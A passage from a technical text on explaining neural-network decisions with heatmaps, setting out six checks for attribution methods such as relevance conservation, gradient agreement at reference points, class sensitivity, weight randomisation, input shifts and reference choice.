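A method can fail this test even if its gradient is correct. Gradient × (input − reference) gives the same result before and after the shift if we move the reference with the input. The test shows that a method has a reference point that someone needs to choose deliberately. Passing it proves little, since the evenly spread heatmap would pass too.

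### A checking procedure

These objections suggest six checks for a heatmap. The first two examine the expansion, the next two test whether the heatmap depends on the decision, and the last two test how much it depends on the reference point.

1. Measure the relevance lost to bias terms. Add up the relevances at every layer and compare each total with the output being explained, before any rescaling. If the output is 10 and the pixels receive 4, the heatmap explains less than half the output, and the layer totals show where the rest went. A loss of this size is a failure if nobody can say what the bias stands for. A correct total is only weak evidence.

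2. Compare the gradients at the input and the reference. For a layer rule, feed each neuron's root into the rest of the network and compare the gradient there with the gradient at the actual activations. Move the root slightly towards the active side first, because software usually sets the gradient exactly at a ReLU's kink to zero. Comparing which ReLUs are on is stricter, because two points with the same ReLUs on always share a linear region. Weight the results by relevance, so that neurons with none don't affect the score. In the two-neuron chain, the slope is 1 at x = 5 and 0 at the root x̃ = 1, which is a clear failure. If most of the relevance passes through such points, the heatmap may still be useful, but we can't cite Taylor's theorem in its support.

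3. Change the class. Explain a second class in an image that contains both objects in different places. A method fails if it highlights both objects equally for either class, or the same object twice. Two classes that depend on the same object, such as two breeds of dog, make a poor test, because similar maps may then be correct.

4. Randomise the upper layers. Replace their weights with random numbers, starting at the output and moving down, and recalculate the heatmap after each layer. The predictions soon become meaningless, and the heatmap should change with them. A failure is a map that still shows a crisp outline of the object. Comparing it with the output of a simple edge detector can help, since a map that resembles the edges of the image may owe little to the network.

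5. Shift the input. Add a constant to every pixel, correct the first layer's biases, and confirm that the output hasn't changed before comparing the heatmaps. In a convolutional network, the padding around the image needs the same constant, or the outputs near the border will differ. A changed heatmap reveals a hidden reference at zero. To repair it, choose the reference explicitly and move it along with the input.

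6. Vary the reference. Recalculate the map with other references that would serve the user's purpose equally well, such as several typical images instead of one, or the w² rule instead of z^B on the pixels. A failure looks like a region that is important with one reference and irrelevant, or of the opposite sign, with another. Some disagreement is legitimate when the references ask different questions, as with the two houses that served as comparisons for the same price. If they were meant to ask the same question, the disputed region shouldn't be part of the explanation.
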